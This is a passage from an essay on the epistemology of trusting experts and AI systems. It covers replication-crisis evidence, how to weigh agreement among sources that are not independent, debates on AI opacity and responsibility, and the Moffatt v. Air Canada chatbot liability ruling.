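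Some fields have made checking much easier. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 recent articles from journals that require authors to share data and code. The Institute for Replication, which ran the project, recruited many of the checkers through one-day "replication games", in which small teams examine a paper in their own field. The teams reproduced about 85 percent of the results. When they changed the analysis in reasonable ways, 72 percent of the significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. These figures probably overstate how reliable research in these fields is, since the journals were among the strictest and more experienced teams found more problems. The share of papers in these journals with data and code attached rose from 59 percent in 2014 to about 90 percent by 2021. Where journals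 appointed a data editor to enforce the rules, much of the improvement came within a year.

### Experts often know which findings will fail

Before several of the replication projects reported their results, other researchers bet on the outcomes in prediction markets. If a contract pays a dollar when a finding replicates, a price of 70 cents means that traders collectively put the chance of replication at about 70 percent. For the 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the market correctly predicted 18 results, while guessing that every study would replicate would have correctly predicted 13. In SCORE, forecasters who discussed the claims in a structured way were right 76 percent of the time and those who traded on them were right 78 percent of the time, by the best measure for each method. The Brazilian forecasters also did fairly well, though their predictions correlated only moderately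 with the results.

The forecasts also make it hard to blame most of the failures on the replicators, as Strack's kind of defence does. If the replicators' blunders had caused most of the failures, people who had seen only the original findings should not have been able to predict them. Gideon Nave, one of the project's leaders, makes this point in a quote published by the Center for Open Science. The argument isn't conclusive, because forecasters might also be good at spotting real effects that are delicate and hard to reproduce. The Brazilian forecasters' ratings of difficulty were somewhat related to how much an effect shrank.

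That experts can do this suggests they meet the first condition, competence. Three automated methods that SCORE tested did not work consistently, but the programme began in 2019, so this result is weak evidence about current AI systems. Many specialists could apparently tell a doubtful finding from a solid one, but laypeople could not learn of those doubts from the journals, which printed both kinds of finding in the same format.

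The forecasters may have relied partly on simple cues. In the Open Science Collaboration's results, 63 percent of the studies with a p-value below 0.001 replicated, compared with 18 percent of those that barely passed the 5 percent threshold. Surprising findings replicated less often than unsurprising ones. The experience and expertise of the original team made almost no difference.

### Does anyone correct the error?

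Finding a mistake helps only if people then stop relying on it. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* follows 98 articles from the 2015 psychology project. Failed replications reduced citations of the original article by only 5 to 9 percent compared with successful ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. Less than 3 percent of the articles that cited an original study also cited its replication, so someone who came across a finding through later papers would rarely have learned that it had failed to replicate.

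*Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) is more encouraging. It covers 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimates that their citations fell by an average of 14 percent over 14 years, with the loss growing over time. Its larger sample makes it the better evidence that failed replications reduce citations. But even by this estimate, a discredited paper keeps most of the citations it would otherwise have had, so its authors face very little penalty for the error.

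Retraction works better. Matt Clancy, in *Does Science Self-Correct?*, describes how Furman, Jensen and Murray compared retracted biomedical papers with neighbouring papers in the same journals and found that citations of the retracted papers dropped quickly. But journals seldom retract a paper only because it failed to replicate, since an honest study can fail too. Retraction is also slow. Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) examined 2,047 retracted biomedical papers and found that retraction took nearly three years on average. *The Lancet* retracted the Surgisphere paper quickly, but it took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a childhood vaccine to autism.

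Expert communities now also have to catch fraud from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts, or places on author lists, to researchers who need publications. In 2023 the publisher Wiley retracted more than 8,000 articles from its Hindawi journals, many of which had got through compromised peer review. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing rapidly* (Richardson et al., 2025) estimated that the number of suspected paper-mill articles was doubling about every year and a half. The total number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years. Retractions were also increasing, but far too slowly to keep up. Most of the checks in the previous section were designed to catch mistakes by researchers doing real work, not fake papers that sellers can place in bulk, sometimes with an editor's help.

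### Did science correct itself?

The optimistic view is that the replication crisis shows expert communities working as they should. Psychologists, not journalists or regulators, uncovered the problem in their own field, and they got little individual credit for it. The British Psychological Society reported that Brian Nosek, who helped lead the 2015 project, described it as science showing "an essential quality, self-correction". Journals then began to reform, and by 2018, 24 of 33 journals in social and personality psychology had adopted some policy on transparency, up from none in 2013.

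Another reform, the registered report, is meant to prevent publication bias. Authors submit their question and methods before they have any results, and the journal decides then whether to publish, so neither can favour positive results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2020) found that about half of registered reports in psychology had positive results, against more than 90 percent of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas or for replications, but it is so large that ordinary journals must have been filtering out many negative results.

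One reason for pessimism is how long all this took. The statistician Theodore Sterling reported in 1959 that nearly every significance test in a sample of psychology articles was positive, and warned that journals might be leaving out negative results. Robert Rosenthal named this the "file drawer problem" in 1979. In the 2008 articles that the Open Science Collaboration sampled, 97 percent of the results were still positive. Psychology had professors, peer review and prestigious journals throughout those decades, so a layperson looking for signs of checking would have found plenty. These signs also did little to separate good papers from bad ones. More than a third of the experiments from *Nature* and *Science* failed to replicate, and Brodeur and colleagues found no connection between authors' characteristics and how robust their results were.

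The pessimists are right about the period before about 2011. The community had the ability to find its mistakes, and some members had described the cause in print, but few had much incentive to look, so the second and third conditions were not met. The optimists are right that the field could still respond to evidence once someone collected it, and data sharing has improved. Whether the reforms have made findings more reliable is still unclear. SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, so most are too early to show an effect, and Brodeur and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias even in articles from 2022 and 2023. In *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, von Hippel calls the reforms healthy but thinks it can be very hard to remove errors from the scientific record, a view the citation studies support.

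### What a layperson should believe

A layperson should give a single new finding much less confidence than its publication seems to justify, especially if it is surprising and comes from a small study. A finding that has passed independent tests deserves more confidence. Of the 125 positive findings in the first calculation, 64 percent were true. If other teams repeat every study with 90 percent power and report every result, they will confirm 72 true findings and only about two false ones, so about 97 percent of the confirmed findings will be true. Even in the field where selective reporting had cut the share to 24 percent, replicating every study once in the same way would raise it to about 85 percent. These figures assume that the replications do not share the original studies' flaws.

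Agreement among many papers is not enough to establish a finding. Roy Baumeister reported in 1998 that self-control runs down with use, and by 2010 reviewers had pooled nearly 200 published tests that seemed to support the idea. In 2016, 23 laboratories ran the same experiment under a preregistered plan and found an effect close to zero. If journals print mainly positive results, published studies can agree for years whether or not the claim is true. The link between smoking and lung cancer is much better established, because it rests on several different kinds of evidence and a rich industry spent decades trying and failing to discredit it.

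Half of published findings fail to replicate, but that figure is for new positive findings in certain fields. Most people who consult an expert ask about older claims, such as whether smoking causes cancer, and experts' answers to those questions are more reliable. The replication figure therefore does not justify a low standard of reliability for AI systems. The fair comparison for an AI system's answer to a medical question is the advice of a competent doctor who knows which claims have held up. A system that faithfully reported whatever the journals had published would fall short of that standard, because it would repeat their false positives.

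No human field checks all its work, so it would be unreasonable to reject an AI system merely because nobody has checked most of its answers. But weak checking among humans cannot justify trust in AI. Where psychologists did not check one another's work properly, laypeople had poor grounds for believing their latest findings, and users have equally poor grounds for believing an AI system that is checked no better. Psychologists discovered how bad the problem was only when they ran tests that could have embarrassed them and published the results either way. Developers who want the public to trust their systems should have to run tests of this kind and publish the results, good or bad.

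## How much is agreement worth when the sources are not independent?

A successful replication adds a lot of support to a finding only if the second team could have got a different result had the first team been wrong. Two teams that use the same faulty questionnaire will probably agree whether or not the finding is true. The same goes for second medical opinions and panels of scientists. Few experts are completely independent of one another, so a layperson needs some idea of how much their agreement is worth without full independence.

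### The guru and his followers

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Goldman argues that a layperson who knows how the followers form their opinions should give them no extra weight, even if there are a thousand of them and each is exactly as reliable as the guru. His proof uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In the proof, H is the claim and X and Y are the two sources.

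1. If the layperson learns only that X believes H, the likelihood ratio is P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false).
2. If she learns that both believe H, it is P(X and Y believe H, if H is true) / P(X and Y believe H, if H is false).
3. The chance that both believe H is the chance that X does, multiplied by the chance that Y does given that X does. So the ratio for two believers equals the ratio for one believer multiplied by P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).
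4. A blind follower believes H whenever X does, whether or not H is true. Both of the probabilities in this last fraction are therefore 1, and Y's belief adds nothing.

The result also holds when Y agrees with X only some of the time. If Y agrees with X 40 percent of the time, whether X is right or wrong, the fraction is 0.4/0.4, which is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector of X. Y's agreement adds support for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when H is false.

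Suppose the layperson initially thinks that H is as likely to be true as false, and that X endorses 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 4, so X's endorsement raises the probability of H from 50 to 80 percent. The table shows the probability of H when different kinds of second source agree with X.

| Second source | Chance of agreeing with X if H is true | Chance of agreeing with X if H is false | Probability of H after both agree |
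|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Occasional follower | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Partly independent expert | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Independent expert as good as X | 80% | 20% | 94% |
| Rival who dislikes agreeing with X | 50% | 5% | 98% |

For the partly independent expert, the ratio is 4 × 0.9/0.6 = 6, and the probability is 6/7. The rival endorses only half of X's true claims, but his agreement is the strongest evidence because he so rarely endorses a false one.

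The independent expert in the table is conditionally independent of X, which means that once we know whether H is true, X's opinion tells us nothing more about what this expert will think. Their opinions will still often match, because both are usually right. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, points out that two students who each answer five-sixths of yes-or-no questions correctly must agree on at least two-thirds of them, even if they have never met. So frequent agreement is not in itself a sign of dependence. The sign to look for is correlated errors, where the sources are wrong on the same questions more often than chance would produce.

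Goldman describes two ways a second expert can be at least partly independent of the first. She can reach her opinion by a separate route, as a second eyewitness or experimenter does. Or she can listen to the first expert's reasons, think of objections he never considered, and agree only after answering them. So agreement among colleagues who talk to each other all day can still be stronger evidence than the opinion of one of them.

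A small group of experts can also outweigh a larger one. If a guru and five blind followers endorse a claim, their six endorsements count as one independent opinion. If two independent experts reject the claim and each independent opinion carries a ratio of 4, the odds are 4 to 1 for the claim and 16 to 1 against. The two dissenters therefore have an 80 percent chance of being right. Goldman makes the same point about creationists, who he assumes depend more on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do on theirs. Even if creationists were more numerous, he would not advise a layperson to side with them.

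### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a yes-or-no question, the votes are independent given the correct answer, and every voter has the same chance of being right, which is above 50 percent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

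If eleven voters judge independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, their majority vote is right about 92 percent of the time. But suppose that half the time, they all copy one voter. The majority is then only as accurate as that voter, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.92, or about 81 percent. Adding voters helps only when nobody copies. Even if a huge group were always right in those cases, its overall accuracy would be 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 1, so no number of voters can raise it above 85 percent.

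Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* that the theorem's famous conclusion, that huge groups are infallible, rests on unjustified premises. They defend the more modest conclusion that larger groups are more reliable. The voters who sometimes copy are consistent with this, since each added voter helps a little. But even the modest conclusion needs assumptions about how the voters' errors arise.

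In one of Barnett's examples, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong without any copying. Suppose half the questions on a yes-or-no test cover well-taught topics, which each student gets right 95 percent of the time, and half cover badly taught ones, which each gets right 45 percent of the time. Each student is right 70 percent of the time overall, but a majority of eleven students is right only about 68 percent of the time. In a very large class, the majority would be right on nearly all the well-taught topics and wrong on nearly all the others, so its accuracy would fall to about 50 percent.

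Independence doesn't guarantee that the majority is right, either. Lahno (2014), in *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth*, points out that the theorem assumes a voter's "yes" is as trustworthy as the same voter's "no", which isn't true of many competent experts. Suppose three doctors judge independently whether a patient has a disease, and the chance beforehand is 50 percent. Each doctor recognises 90 percent of real cases but also raises a false alarm for 40 percent of healthy patients, so each is right 75 percent of the time. A "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while a "no" has a ratio of 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. If two doctors say yes and one says no, the combined ratio is about 0.84, and the patient has only a 46 percent chance of having the disease. The one "no" outweighs the two "yes" votes because these doctors rarely miss a real case.

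Goldman's own claim about independent experts avoids this problem. As Lahno notes, Goldman says only that each extra expert who agrees adds some credibility, not that the side with more experts is probably right.

### What ten estimates are worth

Experts often give numbers, such as a forecast of next year's inflation, and a sensible layperson might take the average. Independent errors partly cancel out in an average, but errors that all go in the same direction do not. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective number of estimates, which is how many independent estimates would give an average of the same accuracy. For n equally accurate estimates whose errors all have the same correlation r with one another, it is

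n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of how widely the average scatters around its expected value. If each estimate has variance v, the average of n independent estimates has variance v/n. If the errors of every pair of estimates have correlation r, the variance of the average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to v/m and solving for m gives the effective number of independent estimates.

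Ten forecasts are worth about 5.3 independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and about 1.6 if it is 0.6. If each forecaster's typical error is 2 percentage points, the average of ten independent forecasts is typically off by about 0.6 points. The typical error rises to about 0.9 points at a correlation of 0.1 and to 1.6 points at 0.6, which is not much better than asking one person.

As the number of forecasters grows, the effective number of independent ones approaches 1/r, where r is the correlation between their errors. A thousand forecasters with a correlation of 0.6 are worth fewer than 1.7 independent ones, so a layperson would do better with two forecasters whose errors are unrelated. The formula may also overstate the group's accuracy, because it leaves out any constant bias. If every forecaster is half a point too low every year, averaging their forecasts will not correct the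 error.

### Followers who are good judges of experts

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that Goldman's principle is true in general and says that the formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt explain the objection in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. Goldman holds the probabilities fixed, but a layperson may change her opinion of the guru when she learns who follows him. For example, sensible people who always believe a particular meteorologist may know nothing about the weather and still be good judges of meteorologists. If they know his record, their following him is a reason to think he is good.

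Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose the layperson thinks the guru is equally likely to be good, with a likelihood ratio of 4 as before, or worthless, endorsing half of all claims whether they are true or false. His endorsement alone then raises the probability of a claim from 50 to 65 percent. She now meets someone who has investigated the guru but never examines his claims. Such investigators follow 90 percent of good gurus and 30 percent of worthless ones. Learning that this person follows him raises the probability that the guru is good to 75 percent, and the probability of the claim to 72.5 percent.

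So Coady is right that people who merely defer can add support for a claim they have never examined. But Goldman's formula gives the same answer if the layperson puts her own uncertainty into it. As far as she can tell, this follower had a 67 percent chance of agreeing with the guru if the claim was true and a 47 percent chance if it was false, because false claims come more often from worthless gurus. The follower therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector from her point of view. However many such followers vouch for the guru, they can at most establish that he is good, and a good guru's word makes the claim only 80 percent likely.

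In a related objection, Lackey distinguishes people who parrot a source from autonomous believers, who consider whether the source is reliable and watch for signs that it is wrong. She thinks autonomous believers add support for a claim even if their belief in it depends completely on the source.

Barnett replies by changing the test for dependence. On his account, Y's opinion depends completely on X's if someone who knew X's opinion could have predicted Y's with certainty. In his example, a student named Chad copies from Beth, whose answers are right five-sixths (about 83 percent) of the time. If Chad always copies, his agreement adds nothing. If he checks her work and catches half of her mistakes, nobody can predict with certainty that he will agree, and his agreement raises the probability that the answer is right to about 91 percent. Agreement from a student as good as Beth who worked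 independently would raise it to 96 percent.

If Chad checks only whether Beth is a reliable student, his judgement that she is reliable is some evidence for her answer. But Barnett points out that this judgement would be equally strong evidence if Chad then fell ill and missed the exam. Once we know his judgement, the answer he copies from her adds no further evidence. This seems to be the best reply to Lackey, and it also applies to Coady's meteorologist.

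Barnett's test also detects dependence between people who have never had any contact. He imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by its strut. The method is right 90 percent of the time, and none of them ever misapplies it. Even if each of them discovered the method alone, anyone who knows one person's verdict on a chicken can predict the rest, so a million verdicts justify 90 percent confidence, the same as one. If a single person using a different but equally reliable method disagrees with all of them, a layperson should think each side equally likely to be right.

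Agreement can also be worth more than it would be between independent sources. If two experts have complementary strengths and almost never make mistakes on the same topics, they will seldom agree on a wrong answer. A patient might learn more from agreement between a surgeon and a radiologist than from agreement between two surgeons.

### Agreement from different points of view

In 2020, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that, given two groups of experts, a claim is more likely to be true when the more autonomous group agrees on it. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, accepts the mathematics but thinks the result depends on one assumption, that both groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since the less autonomous group agrees more often overall, its extra agreement must then be about false claims. If we assume instead that both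 groups are equally likely to agree on false claims, the less autonomous group's agreement is more reliable.

Suppose two experts each accept 80 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones. If they judge independently, both will accept 64 percent of the true claims and 4 percent of the false ones. If half of the claims are true, a claim they both accept has a 94 percent chance of being true.

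- If this leads them to make all the same mistakes, both might accept 64 percent of true claims and 20 percent of false ones, and the chance falls to 76 percent.
- If it leads them to recognise the same truths, both might accept 80 percent of true claims and 4 percent of false ones, and the chance rises slightly to 95 percent.

Experts can influence each other in the second way by explaining their reasons. Wright describes two experts who can each rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, but must combine what they know to rule out all of them.

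Wright concludes that any argument for independence needs a claim about how groups actually reason. He proposes that a group is less likely to wrongly accept a hypothesis if its members examine it from a wider range of relevant critical viewpoints. Thinking for oneself helps because an expert who gives in to a colleague never uses the knowledge that might have exposed the mistake. But it isn't enough, because ten identical experts who each think for themselves would be like one person checking the same evidence ten times. If the question is how a policy will affect long-term unemployment, Wright would expect a macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist to catch more errors than three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve.

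This is plausible, but Wright does not claim to have proved it, and he admits that other features of a group may have the opposite effect. It is also hard to tell which of two real panels covers more of the relevant viewpoints. Adding a viewpoint could do harm if the person who brings it knows much less about the subject. Still, unlike a simple count of experts, his account explains why the best person to add to a panel may be a slightly weaker expert who would notice different mistakes.

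### How independent are human experts?

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that laypeople should treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejected this because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, even if neither has influenced the other. Goldman seems right, since specialists in a field study similar textbooks and have to satisfy similar examiners. Dietrich and Spiekermann see a basic tension between independence and competence. Expert training is an obvious case of it, because medical school makes doctors' mistakes more alike but also far less common.

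Experts also share data. Those who accepted the Surgisphere paper all relied on one database. Their separate judgements could have exposed a bad statistical argument, but gave much less protection against fabricated records. Similarly, when several analysts reanalyze one dataset and agree, their conclusion doesn't depend on one person's choices, but they will all be wrong if the data are wrong.

Shared methods may be the hardest kind of dependence to notice, because the people who use them can work in different countries and never read each other's papers. The published tests of whether self-control runs down with use may have agreed because they shared methods. If small samples and selective reporting are common in a field, its laboratories can all produce the same false result, much as Barnett's chicken-sexers all reach the same verdict. Several AI systems trained on much the same text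 might also produce the same false result. An interest shared by a whole field can have a similar effect.

Some forces also make experts more independent. In Kitcher's model, competition for credit can lead some scientists to work on the less popular approach, and a scientist who hopes to overturn a rival's theory resembles the rival in the table above. The tobacco industry was a rival of this kind, so its failure to discredit the link between smoking and lung cancer is stronger evidence for the link than another friendly reviewer's approval would be.

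No single correlation could describe all experts, since two cardiologists may make unrelated errors about one patient and identical errors about another. Barnett notes that we should ask whether particular opinions are independent, rather than whether the people who hold them are. A layperson can't look up the correlation, but she can sometimes find out whether one expert trained the other or whether both rely on the same study. If three doctors recommend a drug because of one trial, she has learned that three trained people found the trial convincing, which is worth something, but she still has evidence from only one trial.

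## Can an AI system be trusted as an expert is, or only relied on?

When three doctors recommend a drug because of the same trial, each of them vouches for it to the patient. If the drug harms him, he or a medical board can ask them why they believed the trial. A bathroom scale also gives people information they can't check, but nobody could hold it to account for a wrong reading. Many philosophers describe this difference as one between trust and reliance. Relying on something means counting on it to work, and trusting someone also means holding them responsible. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier, someone we trust can betray us, rather than only disappoint us as a faulty scale might.

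People can feel trust toward objects, as a climber may toward a rope. The question here is whether the distinction between trust and reliance affects justification. Answerability is one of the five conditions for believing experts. If a layperson's justification depends on people who take responsibility for what they claim, it does not extend to an AI system that cannot do so, however accurate the system is.

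### Nobody to vouch for the result

In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that the chain has already broken inside science.

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they lack the expertise to check.
2. This is reasonable only if they have good grounds for trusting those colleagues, who can take responsibility for their work.
3. Scientists can also depend on an instrument they don't understand, provided that someone they can trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
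4. Nobody fully understands how some AI systems reach their results, and that includes the developers.
5. So a scientist who depends on such a system has nobody she can reasonably trust to vouch for the result.

The fourth step relies on the idea of opacity. A process is opaque when people cannot follow its steps from input to output. A physicist who doesn't understand a detector can ask the colleague who built it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *essentially* opaque to someone if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. He thought many computer simulations were already too fast and complex for any person or group to follow, and Koskinen applies this idea to AI systems that learn from data.

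She thinks trust must involve responsibility partly because research involves choices about values. Whoever designs a cancer test has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing one tumour. A colleague can defend such a choice, but in a trained image classifier a similar trade-off may result from training without anyone having chosen it. Classifiers can also make strange errors. One team designed a small, brightly coloured patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene containing it as a toaster, and it isn't entirely clear why it worked.

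Koskinen considers three ways to repair the chain. One is to treat the AI system as an instrument and test it thoroughly. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that scientists may rely on an opaque simulation if it consistently gives reliable results, as judged by validation, its history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Koskinen agrees that this describes what scientists do, but she objects that it leaves out responsibility, because even after the testing nobody can answer for the choices inside the system.

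Another possibility is to admit that the AI system has taken over a colleague's role. Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, described the Hubble telescope, its computers and its staff as one system that produces knowledge, but held that only the people in it are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. Giere's account works for a telescope, whose staff can tell when a part is faulty. If nobody can tell when an image classifier is faulty, scientists depend on it much as they depend on a colleague. Koskinen calls such a classifier a "quasi-agent", which has a colleague's influence but cannot take responsibility.

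The last option is to count the scientist and the system as a single extended agent, with the human responsible for both. Some defenders of extended agents require the human to be able to notice when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but perhaps not a subtler mistake. The philosopher Andy Clark drops this requirement because we don't monitor our own memories either. Koskinen replies that science doesn't accept an unexplained memory as a justification. A historian's hunch may come from anywhere, but she has to support it with documents that other historians can read. An opaque classifier's output may have no separate justification of this kind.

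That reply also limits her conclusion. If an AI system only suggests a hypothesis and people then test it in the usual way, she sees no reason to worry about the system's opacity. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's opacity is a concern when someone simply believes its medical answer, but not when they use it to find a medical guideline and then read the guideline.

### Does anyone have to understand all of it?

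The third step may require too much of the people who vouch for an instrument. Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, distinguishes two meanings of "taking responsibility" for a system. It could require fully understanding how the system works internally, or only being able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. Peters thinks the stronger requirement is plainly wrong. Parents are responsible for the damage their three-year-old does, even though they don't understand how the child's brain works. Scientists don't fully understand their own minds either, so by the stronger standard they couldn't take responsibility even for their own conclusions.

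Koskinen answered that scientists can give reasons in public, which lets others judge a conclusion without access to anyone's private thoughts. Peters, in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan and gives as her reasons the plaques she saw, her training and her record of accuracy. Explanation software can offer something similar for an AI system by estimating which features of the input affected the output. Developers can then hide those features and see whether the system does worse. Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof and that current ones may need much improvement. He wants to treat trust as a matter of degree, so that AI-based research might deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

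Peters also worries that Koskinen's standard would let developers disclaim responsibility for a system on the grounds that nobody understands it. Koskinen answers that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for releasing a tool whose workings they cannot vouch for, but that they can't take *informed* responsibility for its individual results.

Peters seems right that full understanding is too much to ask. But if another doctor suggests a different disease, the neuroradiologist can say whether the scan rules it out, and she has to bear the consequences if she turns out to be wrong. Neither her record nor a map of important pixels can replace this. Koskinen's argument therefore still holds in a weaker form, which requires that somebody be able to defend a particular result and bear the consequences if it is wrong.

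### What AlphaFold2 shows

In *Of Opaque Oracles*, the philosopher Jakob Ortmann (2025) denies that even this is necessary. Ortmann's counterexample to Koskinen is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. Biologists rely on AlphaFold2 even though it is a deep neural network, and so opaque in the relevant way. Ortmann argues that they can reasonably do so because tests have shown that the system is reliable for the purpose at hand, and because others can trust the researchers who ran those tests to have done so properly.

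The tests of AlphaFold2 were unusually good because its developers couldn't have trained it on the answers. In CASP, a competition held since 1994, research groups predict protein structures that other scientists have worked out by experiment but not yet published. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in 2020 AlphaFold2 predicted 70 of nearly 100 structures as accurately as experimental methods. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, sat on a panel in 2026 about whether scientists can trust AI. The title of a report on the panel, Mihai's *AI Is Changing Science* (2026), attributes to Nobel laureates the view that trust still comes from "old-fashioned testing".

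This is a good reply to the claim that somebody must understand the system, but it still relies on responsible people. A biologist who has never run such a test trusts the people who did, and they can answer for how they chose the proteins and scored the predictions. On Ortmann's account, the biologist trusts people who have measured the system rather than people who understand it. That is closer to how laypeople depend on medicine, since few doctors can fully explain how a drug works, but they can point to a trial.

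The argument is much harder to extend to a chatbot or an answer engine, a service that replies to a question with a composed answer instead of a list of pages. AlphaFold2 answers one kind of question, and an experiment can eventually settle whether its answer was right. Even so, its reliability varies with the protein. Agarwal and McShan's *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction* describes potential weaknesses with proteins that don't fold into a compact, rigid shape. People ask chatbots about drug doses, tenancy law, their marriages and medieval history, often with details that no test question included. For many of these questions, nobody will run an experiment to check the answer.

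An overall score can therefore mislead. Suppose a test has 900 common questions and 100 unusual ones, and a system gets 891 of the common ones right but only 59 of the unusual ones. Its overall score is 95 percent. For a patient with a rare disease, whose questions are all unusual, the relevant figure is 59 percent. A good specialist would know the case was outside her field and refer the patient to someone else. The patient gets no such warning from the test score unless the testers report the two groups separately.

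Developers also replace their systems every few months. Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, treats an AI system's trustworthiness as holding at a particular time, so last year's results may be weak evidence about the current version.

Some philosophers think reliability isn't enough even in a single well-tested field. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that a doctor who believes an opaque system's output doesn't *know* it is true, even if he has evidence that the system works reliably, because from his position the belief could easily have been false. By contrast, Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Sam Baron's view that a good track record can make it appropriate to trust an AI system nobody can explain. A layperson doesn't need to settle this dispute, because a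 belief can be justified without being knowledge, but she does need to find out whether anyone has tested the system on questions like hers.

### Expert, authority or instrument?

Even if testing can justify belief in an AI system's answers, most definitions of an expert exclude the system. Philosophers usually think that an epistemic authority, someone worth deferring to on a subject, has superior knowledge and shares it through testimony, and that giving testimony requires an intention to communicate. Current AI systems probably have no intentions or beliefs.

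According to Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, the philosopher Rico Hauswald would redefine authority so that AI systems can qualify alongside human beings. Hauswald starts from the practice of deferring and notices that people already defer to things that have no beliefs or give no testimony. On his functional approach, a system's authority depends on the role it plays for the person who defers, not on whether it has a mind. Bell doubts that new definitions help much with the questions people care about, such as when to believe a system. He would rather treat AI systems as if they were human testifiers and check in each case whether the comparison holds in the respects that matter.

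Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that AI systems should not be called experts, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which accurate predictions don't demonstrate. They think a person who uses an AI system skilfully can form a hybrid with it that is both an expert and an authority, and that questions of trust should be about this hybrid. The proposal is attractive for a radiologist who uses AI software and knows where it tends to fail. It is little help to a layperson using a chatbot alone, because she can't supply the understanding that the hybrid needs.

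Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, rejects the argument that AI systems are like experts because both are opaque. According to that argument, a patient can't see inside a cardiologist's reasoning any more than inside a neural network, so if she may trust one blindly, she may trust the other. The earlier account of expert communities supports Boisseau's objection, since a sensible patient's trust in her cardiologist isn't blind. It rests on examinations, colleagues and a licence that the cardiologist could lose.

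Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI system could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede, another philosopher of science, agrees that AI has features of both but draws a more cautious conclusion. He argues that the reasons for believing that instruments and experts are reliable don't carry over to deep learning, so it needs its own justification.

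Majszak and Sartori are right that an authority needn't be an expert in the full sense. But if AI systems are a different kind of authority, the argument from precedent is unsupported, and any reason to believe them has to come from evidence about the systems themselves.

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, March 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, tries to describe what such evidence would look like. It covers AI systems that pursue knowledge without constant human direction and change what people come to know, for instance by running experiments or writing news reports. It leaves aside whether these systems have beliefs, because the effects on people are the same either way. The framework requires three properties that outsiders could verify: competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. It also includes technical records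 of where information came from, and "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's ability to manage without AI.

Competence and falsifiability correspond fairly well to the first two of the five conditions, and the demand for virtuous behaviour resembles Hardwig's requirement that an expert be honest and conscientious. None of the three makes anyone face consequences for an error. Even if a system were competent, open to refutation and careful about uncertainty, a user who lost money because of a wrong answer would still need a person or a company to complain to.

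### Who pays for a wrong answer?

*Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) argues that researchers who hand work to AI remain just as responsible for mistakes in the final product, although they may sometimes share that responsibility with the AI's designers. Courts have generally been quick to hold the user or the business responsible, and slower to hold the designers responsible.

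In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. According to its answer, customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. When Moffatt claimed the money, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation.

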